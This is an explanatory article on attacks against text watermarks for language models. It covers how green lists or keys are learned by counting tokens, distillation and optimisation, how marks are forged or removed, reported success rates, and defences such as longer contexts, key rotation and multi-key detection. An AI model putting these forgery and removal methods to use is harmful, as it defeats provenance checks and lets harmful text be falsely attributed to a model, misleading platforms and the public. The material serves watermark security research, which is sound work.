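# Can a generative model's watermarking key be learned from its outputs?

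## What is a watermarking key, and what counts as leaking it?

A watermark for a generative model is a faint statistical pattern that the model's operator puts into everything the model produces, so that software can later recognise the output as machine-made. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone who holds a secret, called the watermarking key, can test a paragraph for it. Ordinary writing would almost never contain it. When Jovanović, Staab and Vechev published *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), they knew of no watermarked language model in public use. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark the text of their models.

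Most schemes use the same key to embed the watermark and to detect it. *MARKMYWORDS* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) calls these symmetric-key watermarks. The operator can't use a new key for each text, because the detector can't tell which key marked a text and would have to try every key ever used. Each extra key adds computing time and gives unwatermarked text another chance to match by accident. The same key therefore marks an enormous number of outputs, and anyone with an account can collect as many of them as the account allows. Whether these outputs reveal the key depends on what the key does inside the model and on what counts as "the key".

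### Where a mark can live

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 tokens or more. At each step it computes a score $l_k$, called a logit, for every token $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The text watermarks relevant here either change the probabilities or leave them alone and use the key to determine which token the model draws.

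Either way, the model must have a choice of next token. Entropy measures how much choice there is, and for probabilities $p_k$ it equals $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ bits. Two equally likely tokens give one bit and sixteen give four, but if one token has a 99% chance and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama". Forcing a different token would ruin the text, while allowing "Obama" would provide no evidence of a watermark, since a human would have written the same.

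In *Lecture 7*, their notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Mantri and Wang (2026) turn this into an impossibility argument. Suppose a prompt has only one correct answer, so that a person and the model produce the same string. A detector that flags the string will be wrong when the person wrote it, and one that doesn't will miss it when the model did. No way of using keys avoids this problem, so guarantees of detection always require the text to contain enough entropy.

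### The red-green watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most later work attacks or improves on. For each new token, the generator does the following.

1. It takes the last $h$ tokens, the context. In the simplest version $h = 1$.
2. It feeds the context and the key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and context.
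3. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list with the remainder.
4. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
5. It applies the softmax function to the altered scores and draws the next token as usual.

Adding $\delta$ to the green tokens' logits multiplies the odds of green against red by $e^\delta$, which is about 7.4 at $\delta = 2$. If the model was evenly split between green and red tokens, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. A red token that had 99% of the probability still keeps 93%, even if all the other tokens are green. The bias therefore mostly affects choices where the model has several plausible options, and has little effect on near-certain tokens such as "Obama" after "Barack".

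The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It walks through a text, recomputes the green list for each context with the key, and counts how many tokens fall in their list. If the writer knew nothing of the lists, about $\gamma T$ of $T$ tokens should be green by luck. The z-score states how far the actual count $g$ lies above that, in units of the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

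An unmarked 200-token text should have around 100 green tokens when $\gamma = 0.5$, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which at this length requires at least 129 green tokens. With $\delta = 2$ and OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, their watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, or a $z$ of about 8.4. The test flagged 98.4% of them, and the ones it missed were mostly low-entropy text. In one, the model repeated a sports interview from its training data nearly word for word, and $z$ was −1.13.

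A false positive is a text that the detector flags although it was written without the key. At a threshold of 4, the calculated false-positive rate is 3 in 100,000, so a platform that screened a million human texts of this kind would wrongly flag about thirty. The calculation treats tokens as independent, but real writing contains repeated phrases. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", for example, an article about him gains a green token each time his full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. Soundness is a stricter requirement from cryptography. It means that, for every fixed text, the detector has at most a negligible probability of flagging that text when the key is chosen at random. Mantri and Wang require this probability to be at most $2^{-\lambda}$, where the security parameter $\lambda$ is commonly 128. Robustness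 means that the detector still finds the mark after a specified kind of editing.

Soundness applies only to texts that are independent of the key, so it doesn't cover a text written by someone who has studied the key's effects.

### What the key protects

The simplest version of the scheme has no secret, because its hash function and random number generator are public. A social media platform could run the detector by itself, but so could anyone who wanted to write green text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also offer a private mode, in which a pseudorandom function (PRF) with a secret key replaces the public hash.

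A PRF is a family of functions $F_k$, one for each key $k$, that are easy to compute for anyone who has $k$. The definition imagines an observer $A$ who may submit inputs and see the resulting values, and who has to say whether they come from $F_k$ with a random key or from a truly random function $R$. The family is pseudorandom if every efficient observer does almost no better than guessing:

$$\left|\Pr[A^{F_k} \to 1] - \Pr[A^{R} \to 1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

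Mantri and Wang set $\varepsilon = 2^{-\lambda}$. The key must then be at least $\lambda$ bits long, because an observer could guess a shorter one with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. Kirchenbauer and colleagues name the standard cipher AES and the standard hash function SHA-3 as candidates.

The definition protects the stored bits of the key, the seed. An observer who could work out the seed from the values could recompute those values, see that they matched, and so tell $F_k$ from $R$, which the definition rules out. (The guarantee holds for a real PRF, not for anything that happens to run with a secret number in it. In their own experiments Kirchenbauer and colleagues drew the lists with PyTorch's ordinary random number generator, a tool made for simulation, where nobody is trying to keep a secret.)

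The marking rule, as distinct from the seed that determines it, specifies which tokens are green after each context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of one token, there are 50,000 green lists, or 2.5 billion assignments of a colour to a token, all computed from a seed that might be 128 bits long. With a context of three tokens, there are more than $10^{18}$ assignments.

A PRF gives the marking rule only limited protection. It guarantees that values already seen don't help to predict unseen ones, but it isn't meant to hide the values already seen. Mantri and Wang's notes describe the standard use of a PRF to authenticate messages, in which the sender attaches the value $F_k(m)$ to a message $m$ as a tag. An eavesdropper may read many messages with their tags and still can't produce the tag for a new message. That is enough for authentication because a forger needs a new message,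 but a text watermark with a short context has hardly any new inputs. The word "the" appears in almost every text, and each time it does, the token after it gives a small, noisy hint about the green list for "the". With enough text, an attacker can estimate that list by counting, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues say this works "even if the underlying key is unknown". A longer context makes the lists harder to learn, but then changing one word disrupts the lists for several tokens after it, which makes the mark easier to damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a context of two or three tokens as a compromise for the basic scheme.

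### Four degrees of leakage

"The key has leaked" can thus mean several things, and the published attacks differ a good deal in which of them they achieve.

**The attacker recovers the seed.** This breaks the watermark completely, because anyone with the seed can compute every green list, including those for contexts that have never occurred, just as the operator can. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, consider this significantly harder than removing or forging a mark. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) appears to do it for another text watermark, estimating the secret key from a few samples by solving an optimisation problem. The watermark is distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over random keys, a single output has exactly the distribution of the unmarked model. The "key" that the attack estimates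 is a long, fixed list of random values that the generator cycles through. An operator may well have expanded that list from a shorter seed, which would remain secret, but its secrecy would no longer protect the watermark. An attacker can also recover only part of a key. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) reports an attack that, in tests on a language model, recovers on average 8.8 rows of the matrix that makes up the secret key.

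**The attacker recovers the marking rule**, or a usable part of it. Jovanović and colleagues query a watermarked model and, without the seed, build a function that scores how likely each token is to be green in a given context. The queries cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack stealing. They count anything the attacker can reuse as stolen, whether it is a green list, a table of token counts or a second model trained to imitate the marked one.

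**The attacker can detect the mark.** In the strong form, the attacker can tell whether a given text is marked, which a good copy of the marking rule makes possible. In the weak form, they can tell only whether a model is marked at all. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by asking a model to finish a sentence with a random word from a short list of fruits, while varying the digits just before the answer. An ordinary model's choice of fruit hardly depends on the digits, but a red-green model's choice varies sharply with them because each new context brings a new green list. The test costs under $3 on average and doesn't reveal a green list that could be used for anything else. The paper's tests found no watermark on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but they cover only three families of scheme and could have missed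 a different design. A watermark is called undetectable if no efficient attacker without the key can pass even the weak form of the test, however many prompts they choose.

**The attacker can forge the mark**, also called spoofing, by producing content that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. A forger doesn't need an accurate copy of the marking rule. In the example above, 129 green tokens out of 200 (64.5%) were enough. Someone who picks tokens they believe are green and is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing, will usually land near or above that threshold. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the threshold drops to about 56%. The detector is useful because it adds up many weak signals, but this also lets a forger succeed with many weak guesses. Using their stolen scores, Jovanović and colleagues got the detector to accept forged texts as watermarked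 more than 80% of the time.

Some forgeries require no knowledge of the marking rule. If a watermark is robust, an attacker can ask the model for a harmless text and change a few words to make it offensive or false, and the mark will survive. Zhao and colleagues conclude that robustness is incompatible with the strictest form of unforgeability, under which nobody without the key can produce any marked content that the model did not output verbatim. They propose two separate tests, one that tolerates edits for detecting machine-made text and an exact one for assigning blame. In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) describe a worse variant for watermarks that carry a user's account number. Using a few accounts of their own and the model's logits, they replace the account number in a marked text with another user's, again without the key.

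Anyone who has the seed can derive the marking rule, and anyone who has the marking rule can detect and forge the watermark. The reverse mostly doesn't hold. An attacker who can forge the watermark may know only part of the marking rule or none of it, and one who knows the whole rule may be no closer to recovering the seed. A proof that the seed is safe therefore doesn't rule out most of what an operator worries about, such as an attacker learning the marking rule or forging the watermark.

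### What the attacker has to work with

Analyses of watermarks normally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. Carmona and colleagues point out that this is realistic for text watermarks, since the large providers have published how theirs work. Analyses differ in what access they assume the attacker has.

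The weakest attacker only *sees outputs*, such as marked texts collected from the web. Unmarked text for comparison helps a lot, because a word that often follows "the" in marked text may also do so in ordinary English. Texts the model wrote before the operator switched on the watermark are ideal, but Jovanović and colleagues found that text from a different, freely available model works nearly as well.

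An attacker who *chooses prompts* can do more, because they can steer the model into the contexts they want to study, as in the fruit test. Some interfaces also return token probabilities or logits, and a few published attacks depend on these.

A third attacker *queries the detector*. A yes or no answer lets attackers check their own forgeries. An exact z-score reveals far more, and Jovanović and colleagues exclude that case from their study because it directly exposes the red and green lists. Piet and colleagues recommend that operators return only a yes or no, limit the number of queries and watch for clusters of near-identical texts.

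In other schemes, the attacker *holds a public key*. The operator embeds the mark with a secret key and publishes a second key that can only detect the mark. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) sets out the requirement that an attacker who has the public key and every detail of the algorithms should still be unable to forge a mark that belongs to someone else's secret key. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement, in which the operator keeps a master key and issues limited detection keys derived from it, so the attacker may be someone who legitimately received one.

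Finally, the attacker may have *obtained part of the key* through a careless backup, a side channel in the hardware, or a partial break that reveals a few rows of a matrix. The PRF definition doesn't cover this attacker, because it assumes the key is chosen at random and wholly unknown. If half of a 128-bit seed is public, the attacker has at most $2^{64}$ candidates to try instead of $2^{128}$.

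## Can an attacker learn a red-green watermark by counting words?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned from the start that an attacker can learn green lists by counting which tokens follow each context in marked text. Whether the attack is practical depends on how many times a context must occur before the attacker can tell its green list from noise, and on how often contexts occur in the text the attacker can obtain.

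### What fifty occurrences reveal

Suppose an unmarked model would follow the word "very" with "good" 10% of the time, and that green tokens hold half of the total probability. With $\delta = 2$, the watermark multiplies the weight of every green token by $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The total weight rises from 1 to $0.5 \times 7.39 + 0.5 \approx 4.19$, and the softmax function divides everything by this total. The new probability of "good" is therefore

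$$\frac{0.10 \times 7.39}{4.19} \approx 0.176 \ \text{ if it is green,} \qquad \frac{0.10}{4.19} \approx 0.024 \ \text{ if it is red.}$$

In 50 occurrences of "very", an attacker should see "good" about 8.8 times if it is green and 1.2 times if it is red. These counts vary by chance, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.1, but an attacker who calls the token green whenever it appears at least four times will be wrong only 1.6% of the time if it is green and 3.1% of the time if it is red.

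Rarer tokens need more data. A token with a base probability of 1% needs roughly 500 occurrences of the context for the same confidence. This gives the operator only limited protection, because a forger mostly wants to write the likely continuations, which counting reveals first.

The harder problem for the attacker is that the 10% varies, because how often "good" follows "very" depends on the rest of the sentence. If the marked texts are restaurant reviews and the comparison texts are medical reports, "good" will look green even if it is red, and collecting more of both won't help. Jovanović and colleagues therefore send the same prompts to the marked model and to an unmarked model of their own, so that both sets of texts cover the same subjects.

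### How fast the contexts multiply

"The" makes up about one word in twenty of English text, so a thousand words contain 50 occurrences of it. For other contexts, the number of possibilities matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of $h$ tokens there are $50{,}000^h$ contexts. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens, or at most 24 million tokens. If language used all contexts equally, each would appear this often in their collection:

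| Context length | Possible contexts | Average appearances of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed list) | 1 | 24 million |
| 1 | 50,000 | 480 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 0.01 |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 0.0000002 |

Going from one token of context to two doesn't necessarily end the attack, because a forger only needs the lists for some of the contexts that come up in the text they want to write. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that tabulating every list by brute force takes on the order of $50{,}000^{1+h}$ tokens with a context of $h$ tokens, which is hopeless when $h$ is large. But phrases such as "one of the" turn up constantly, while nearly all of the 125 trillion possible triples never occur.

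### Watermark stealing

Jovanović and colleagues turned counting into an automated attack and were the first to test it broadly. For each token $T$ and context $c$, their attacker estimates how often $T$ follows $c$ in the marked text, $\hat p_w$, and in the unmarked text, $\hat p_b$. The ratio becomes a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(T, c) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\dfrac{\hat p_w(T \mid c)}{\hat p_b(T \mid c)},\ 2\right) & \text{if the ratio is at least 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

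In the example above, "good" would have a ratio of 1.76 and a score of 0.88 if it were green, and a ratio of 0.24 and a score of 0 if it were red. The cap at 2 limits the influence of outliers, and the attacker discards scores based on very few occurrences. To forge a text, the attacker generates it with an ordinary model and raises the logit of each candidate token in proportion to its score, much as the watermark raises the logits of green tokens.

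Their main target was SelfHash, a variant that looks back three tokens and that earlier work had considered safe from spoofing. A hash function gives every token a number. To colour a candidate token, the generator takes the smallest number among the candidate and the three tokens before it, and combines this with the candidate's own number and the key. The colour of "good" therefore depends on "good" and at most one of the preceding tokens. If "very" has the smallest number in both "the food was very good" and "they all felt very good", then "good" has the same colour in both, and the attacker can combine the evidence from the two phrases. The rule covers 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, no more than the rule for a one-token context.

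The attacker can't see which of the three tokens matters, but can infer it by comparing the statistics for single tokens with those for pairs. The final score adds the evidence for the full context (weight 1), for the token that seems to matter (0.5), and for the candidate regardless of context (0.25). Without this pooling, the success rate against SelfHash fell from around 80% to below 50%.

The 30,000 responses cost $42, and about 10,000 gave nearly the same result. A forgery counted as a success only if the detector, which had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 rated the writing at least 6.5 out of 10. The ranges below cover two victim models and two sets of prompts. The forger's own model was Mistral-7B.

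| Scheme | What decides a token's colour, besides the key | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list) | 79–85% |
| KGW-Hard | The previous token (the model may never use red tokens) | 89–97% |
| KGW-Soft | The previous token | 82–96% |
| SelfHash | The token itself and at most one of the previous three | 81–87% |
| KGW2-Sum | The sum of the hashes of the previous three tokens | 54–77% |

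One set of prompts consisted of requests for harmful content. Llama-13B, the larger victim model, refused them all, but 87% of the forged answers to them carried its SelfHash watermark and passed the quality test.

The KGW2-Sum result is surprising because all three preceding tokens affect the colour, so there is little data to pool. The detector's threshold helps explain it. *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) reuses the settings of the 2024 attack and gives them as $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 4$. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens. Unwatermarked text has 25% green tokens on average, and at that length a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand flags anything above about 31%. A forger who picks green tokens 90% of the time in familiar contexts, and guesses elsewhere, reaches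 that threshold if one context in ten is familiar.

These settings also make the watermark unusually easy to see. If green tokens start with a quarter of the total probability, a bias of 4 makes each one 3.8 times as likely. A bias of 2 makes each one only 1.76 times as likely if they start with half.

### Later attacks, and a disagreement about the first one

An attacker can also learn the rule through distillation, which doesn't require building a table. They fine-tune a copy of a model on marked outputs until the copy produces the mark by itself. Carmona and colleagues tested this with 10,000 texts and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate. For a one-token context, the detector accepted 57% of the copy's texts when the victim was OPT-1.3B and 83% when it was Mistral-7B. For a single fixed list, it accepted 97% and 100%, respectively. Distillation isn't clearly better than counting,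 though, because a plain counting attack on the one-token scheme reached 81% for OPT-1.3B and 55% for Mistral-7B with only 200 texts.

Another approach uses a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each token gets a 1 for green or a 0 for red, and software looks for the assignment that best fits the marked texts and a set of reference texts. Li and colleagues ran this attack on 2,000 texts and used the result only to remove marks. The attack removed 17% and 33% of them in two tests with a one-token context, and 72% and 78% with a three-token context. Ordinary paraphrasing also removed more marks in the three-token tests, because any rewording does more damage to a mark with a long context. The higher figures therefore don't show that the attack learned the longer rule better.

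The attack of Jovanović and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows how the watermark uses the context. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption with an attack called Adaptive Stealing, which builds eight tables, one for every way of using or ignoring each of the three preceding tokens. At each step of the forgery, it chooses the table whose favoured tokens best match what followed the same context in the collected texts. When the attack learned from 10,000 marked texts and used the open model Qwen2.5-7B to write the forgeries, the detector accepted 36–48% of them as watermarked at a 1% false-positive rate, against 6–19% for the older attack. Its forgeries scored about as well with 2,000 texts as the older attack's did with 10,000. Both attacks did better with each of the four other forging models tested, and best when the forger's model used the same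 vocabulary as the victim. With a shared vocabulary, the detector accepted at least 90% of the adaptive forgeries.

De-Mark has the highest success rates. The attacker queries the marked model about particular tokens instead of waiting for contexts to recur, and uses the model's token scores where they are available. Li and colleagues produced 100 forgeries in each of four settings, and the detector accepted 98–100% of them. Only 47–64% both passed the detector and were rated acceptable in quality by an automatic judge. Each run made about 20,000 token queries and took more than 11 hours, not counting preparation. De-Mark did as well with a three-token context as with a one-token context, probably because the attacker can query a context when they need it, without having seen it before.

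In the same comparison, the attack of Jovanović and colleagues failed almost completely. Other researchers who tested it on red-green schemes got very different results:

| Test of the 2024 attack | Marked texts | False-positive rate | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues, one-token context | 30,000 | 0.1% | 82–96% |
| Carmona and colleagues, one-token context | 5,000–12,000 | 5% | 90–94% |
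| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B as the forger's model | 10,000 | 1% | 6–19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, other models with a different vocabulary | 10,000 | 1% | 35–59% |
| Zhang and colleagues, same vocabulary | 10,000 | 1% | 59–89% |
| Li and colleagues, one- and three-token contexts | 30,000 | 1% | 0–1% |

The strength of the watermark probably explains some of the pattern. Li et al. and Zhang et al. both used a bias of 2, and in Li et al.'s runs the detector recognised only 56–80% of the victim's genuine texts, so the attacker was learning from a weak signal. The strictness of the detector can't explain the pattern, since the original test was the strictest.

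The way the attack was set up may matter more. Both groups had it count contexts of three tokens even when the watermark used only one, which spreads the evidence about "very" over thousands of different triples. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forgery gets a higher score from the detector than a randomly chosen unmarked text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against a watermark with a one-token context, a table that counted only the right token reached 0.997, while one that counted all three reached 0.584. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence that red-green watermarks resist counting. It does show that an attacker can fail badly by counting the wrong contexts, and Adaptive Stealing is a way to avoid this.

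### Longer contexts

The obvious defense is a longer context, which makes counting harder but the watermark easier to break. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that with a five-token context and half the vocabulary green, changing one token adds an average of 2.5 red tokens later in the text. Carmona and colleagues measured both effects. They express the damage from rewording as the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that remains after DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, rewrites the text.

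| Context | Forgeries accepted (best attack tried) | Advantage left after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 90–94% | 72–82% |
| Previous four tokens | 5–7% | 21–22% |

Since the detector also accepts 5% of unwatermarked texts, the forger learned almost nothing about the four-token rule. Carmona and colleagues conclude that nobody can forge such watermarks, but their data don't support a claim that broad. The only attack they ran on the four-token red-green scheme counted words in 200 texts. Jovanović and colleagues used 30,000 texts and forged a three-token scheme more than half the time, though with a stronger mark. Carmona and colleagues did try the larger attacks on two other watermarks that depend on several preceding tokens, and the detector accepted at most 9% of those forgeries. A long context makes the attack harder, but nobody has shown how many texts an attacker would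 need to break a four-token red-green scheme, or that no practical number would be enough.

Having more green lists slows counting, but a longer context does not always mean more lists. Zhang and colleagues tested contexts of one, two, three and four tokens, and Adaptive Stealing reached AUCs of 0.91, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.61 respectively. Their version of the watermark uses only the leftmost token of the context, so a "context of four" means the single token four places back, and there are still only 50,000 green lists. The attack failed at four because it looked back only three places and missed the token that determines the green list. With contexts of two and three, a table built on the correct token scored above 0.99, and there is no reason to expect a different result at four if the attacker looks one place further back.

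SelfHash has the same weakness. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the idea behind it to escape the trade-off by looking at several tokens but depending on only one of them at a time. This limits the damage from edits, since changing one of the $h$ preceding tokens affects the colour with probability only $1/h$. But relying on one token at a time also allowed Jovanović and colleagues to pool their evidence. SelfHash is also slow, because the generator has to work out a separate colour for each candidate token. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, writing 200 tokens took over 300 seconds with SelfHash and under 10 with the basic scheme.

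A short context makes forgery easier and may not even make the mark more robust, because someone who has learned the green lists can also use them to remove it. Jovanović and colleagues found that, with a one-token context, ordinary paraphrasing removed the mark from 26–38% of long texts, while a paraphraser with access to the stolen scores removed it from 77–85%.

Carmona and colleagues propose a different compromise, called KeyedLex. It has four secret green lists, and the grammar of each sentence determines which list applies to the next. The detector tries all four lists on every sentence, so it can find the mark even if someone has reworded the sentence before it. The best forgeries passed 33% of the time on one model and 56% on the other, and the most damaging edits removed 53% and 60% of the detector's advantage. These forgery rates are lower than one might expect, given that an attacker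 has only four lists to learn instead of 50,000. One reason is that the detector is hard to pass. Even a forger given the true lists passed only 56% of the time on the first model, where the detector also missed 12.5% of genuine watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Replacing the key regularly

An operator could instead keep the context short and change the key before anyone has collected enough text. The key might have to change at least once an hour. At the prices Jovanović and colleagues paid, 2,000 responses cost about $3, and an attacker sending one request every 1.8 seconds would collect them in an hour. Using several accounts would take less time.

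Rotating the key every hour is statistically workable. A year of rotation produces 8,760 keys, and the detector must try them all on any text of unknown date. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 3 in 100,000, the operator would have to raise the threshold from $z = 4$ to about 5.8. For a 200-token text with half the vocabulary green, that means 141 green tokens instead of 129, and watermarked texts in the original experiments averaged 159.5. The added computation is a bigger drawback, since every check takes 8,760 tests, plus as many again for each further year.

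A more basic problem with rotation is that a stolen key stays useful after the operator replaces it. A forger who learned Tuesday's green lists can write a text on Friday, and the detector will report that the model wrote it on Tuesday. The operator can prevent this by removing old keys from the detector, but then it will also miss genuine texts from Tuesday. Rotation works best where a text comes with a date that the forger can't fake, such as a platform's record of when a user posted it.

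### Several keys at once

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a variation in which the operator keeps several keys and picks one at random for each response. The detector tests all of them. An attacker who pools many responses then sees a mix of different green lists. If the operator also makes every token green under exactly half of the keys, the biases cancel, and the average frequencies reveal nothing about the lists. But because each response uses a single key, tokens that share a colour under that key tend to appear together, which could allow an attacker to sort the responses by key before counting.

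If the lists are independent, even the blend is informative. With four keys, 5 tokens in 16 are green under at least three of them. A forger who uses only these tokens will write text that is 80% green under each key on average. A detector that accepts a match with any key would easily accept this text, and Jovanović and colleagues report successfully spoofing a server with multiple keys in an experiment.

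Aremu and colleagues address this by adding a rule that the detector accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. They count a text that matches several keys as a forgery, because the model uses only one key at a time and a forger who has learned a blend of keys will tend to produce text that matches several. The method treats the underlying watermark as a black box, so it works with any scheme that has a key.

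They describe the forger's success rate as approaching a theoretical bound of $1/r$ for $r$ keys, however many texts the forger collects. The theorem in the paper gives a different bound. It treats the $r$ tests as independent, each with a probability $\alpha$ of a match, so that the probability of exactly one match is

$$r\alpha(1-\alpha)^{r-1} \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}$$

The right-hand side is 50% with two keys and 42% with four, and it never falls below about 37%, however many keys the operator adds. If the forger can't tell the keys apart, each key is equally likely to be the only one that matches, so the probability that a particular key is the only match is at most $1/r$. But the detector accepts text that matches exactly one key, whichever key that is, so $1/r$ doesn't bound the forger's overall chance of success.

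In the theorem, $\alpha$ is the rate at which unmarked text matches a key by accident, so the proof assumes that the forger learned nothing from stealing. The bound still holds if $\alpha$ is instead the forger's chance of matching each key, provided that the matches are independent and equally likely. It doesn't apply to a forger who can sort the responses by key, because they can learn one key and ignore the others. In their standard text experiments, Aremu and colleagues didn't tell the attackers about the multi-key defence, so those tests don't meet Kerckhoffs's principle. They also tested stronger attackers, who knew which key had marked some of the texts.

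Using $r$ keys adds less overhead than rotation. Detection takes $r$ tests instead of one. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% with four keys raises the threshold for each key from $z = 2.33$ to 2.81, or from 117 green tokens to 120 in a 200-token text with $\gamma = 0.5$.

The harm to honest users may be greater. Suppose someone puts two answers from the same model into one document, each with 200 tokens, of which 160 are green under its own key. With four keys, the two answers have different keys three times out of four. When the keys differ, about 260 of the document's 400 tokens are green under each of them. Both keys then have a $z$ of 6, so the detector reports a forgery even though the model wrote every word.

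## Do distortion-free watermarks hide their key better?

Counting works against a red-green watermark because green words appear more often than they would in unwatermarked text. A distortion-free watermark seems to remove this evidence, since it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key only to decide which token the model draws. Claude's watermark is distortion-free. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces the approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

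However, that property concerns only a single output, averaged over random keys, while an operator uses one key for millions of outputs.

### Aaronson's sampling rule

Anthropic gives the example of a model that has written "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose each has a 50% chance. An ordinary generator settles the choice with a fresh random number. Aaronson's rule, also called Gumbel or exponential sampling, computes the random numbers from the key:

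1. The generator feeds the key and the last few tokens into a PRF, which returns a number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 for every token $k$ in the vocabulary.
2. It raises each number to the power $1/p_k$, where $p_k$ is the model's probability for that token.
3. It writes the token with the highest result.

If the PRF returns 0.8 for "grey" and 0.6 for "overcast", the results are $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the model writes "grey". An unlikely word is chosen only if its number is very close to 1. For a word with a probability of 1%, even 0.99 becomes $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

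The rule reproduces the model's probabilities exactly if the numbers are random. The token with the highest $u_k^{1/p_k}$ also has the lowest $-\ln(u_k)/p_k$, which is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_k$. Among several independent events of this kind, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates here add up to 1, so the rule picks token $k$ with probability $p_k$.

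The detector recomputes $u$ for each token in a text and adds up $-\ln(1-u)$. A token chosen without the key contributes 1 on average, while a token chosen with the key from two equally likely candidates contributes 1.5 on average.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, dispute that Aaronson's rule is distortion-free, even for one response. If the same context occurs twice in a response, the PRF returns the same numbers both times, so the model tends to repeat itself. They found this repetition easy to notice with prompts that make similar contexts recur, such as a request for a list of 20 movies.

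### A list of random numbers

Kuditipudi and colleagues replace the hash of the context with a key sequence, a long list of random elements that the operator draws once and shares with the detector. Each response starts at a random position in the list, called the offset. The generator uses one element per token and returns to the beginning of the list when it reaches the end.

If the only possible tokens are 0 and 1, each element of the list can be a single number $\xi$ between 0 and 1. The generator writes 0 if $\xi$ is at most the model's probability of a 0, and otherwise writes 1. For a full vocabulary, the scheme's most effective version uses the exponential rule and takes its numbers from the list.

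The detector slides a text along the list, looks for the best match, and checks whether random lists match equally well. Changing a word doesn't affect the random numbers used to choose its neighbours, so the watermark survives a lot of editing. With two of their three test models, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect the watermark from 35 tokens, even after randomly editing 40–50% of them.

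Their guarantee covers several responses at once only if the generator never reuses an element of the list. A million responses of 800 tokens would require a list of at least 800 million elements. Detection takes computation proportional to the length of the list, so it would take about three million times as much as with a list of 256.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. As *MirrorMark* (2026) and Zhang and colleagues describe it, the generator does the following.

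1. It hashes the last few tokens with a series of secret keys, one for each round. The result for each round gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
2. It draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's ordinary distribution, where $m$ is the number of rounds. The same token can appear many times.
3. It pairs the candidates. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and chance decides ties.
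4. It pairs the winners using the next round's bits, and continues until one candidate remains.

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses 31 rounds and a context of four tokens. That would take more than two billion candidates for every token of text, so software skips the draw and computes the winner's probabilities with a formula. In each round, a token with probability $p_k$ and bit $g_k$ gets the new probability

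$$p'_k = p_k(1 + g_k - r),$$

where $r$ is the total probability of all tokens that have a 1.

If "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, then $r = 0.5$, and "grey" rises to 75% while "overcast" falls to 25%. If the bits are reversed, "grey" falls to 25%. If they are equal, neither probability changes. Averaged over all keys, the probability of "grey" is 50%, the same as without the watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem that, with two candidates per match, the average equals the model's own probability for any distribution and any number of rounds.

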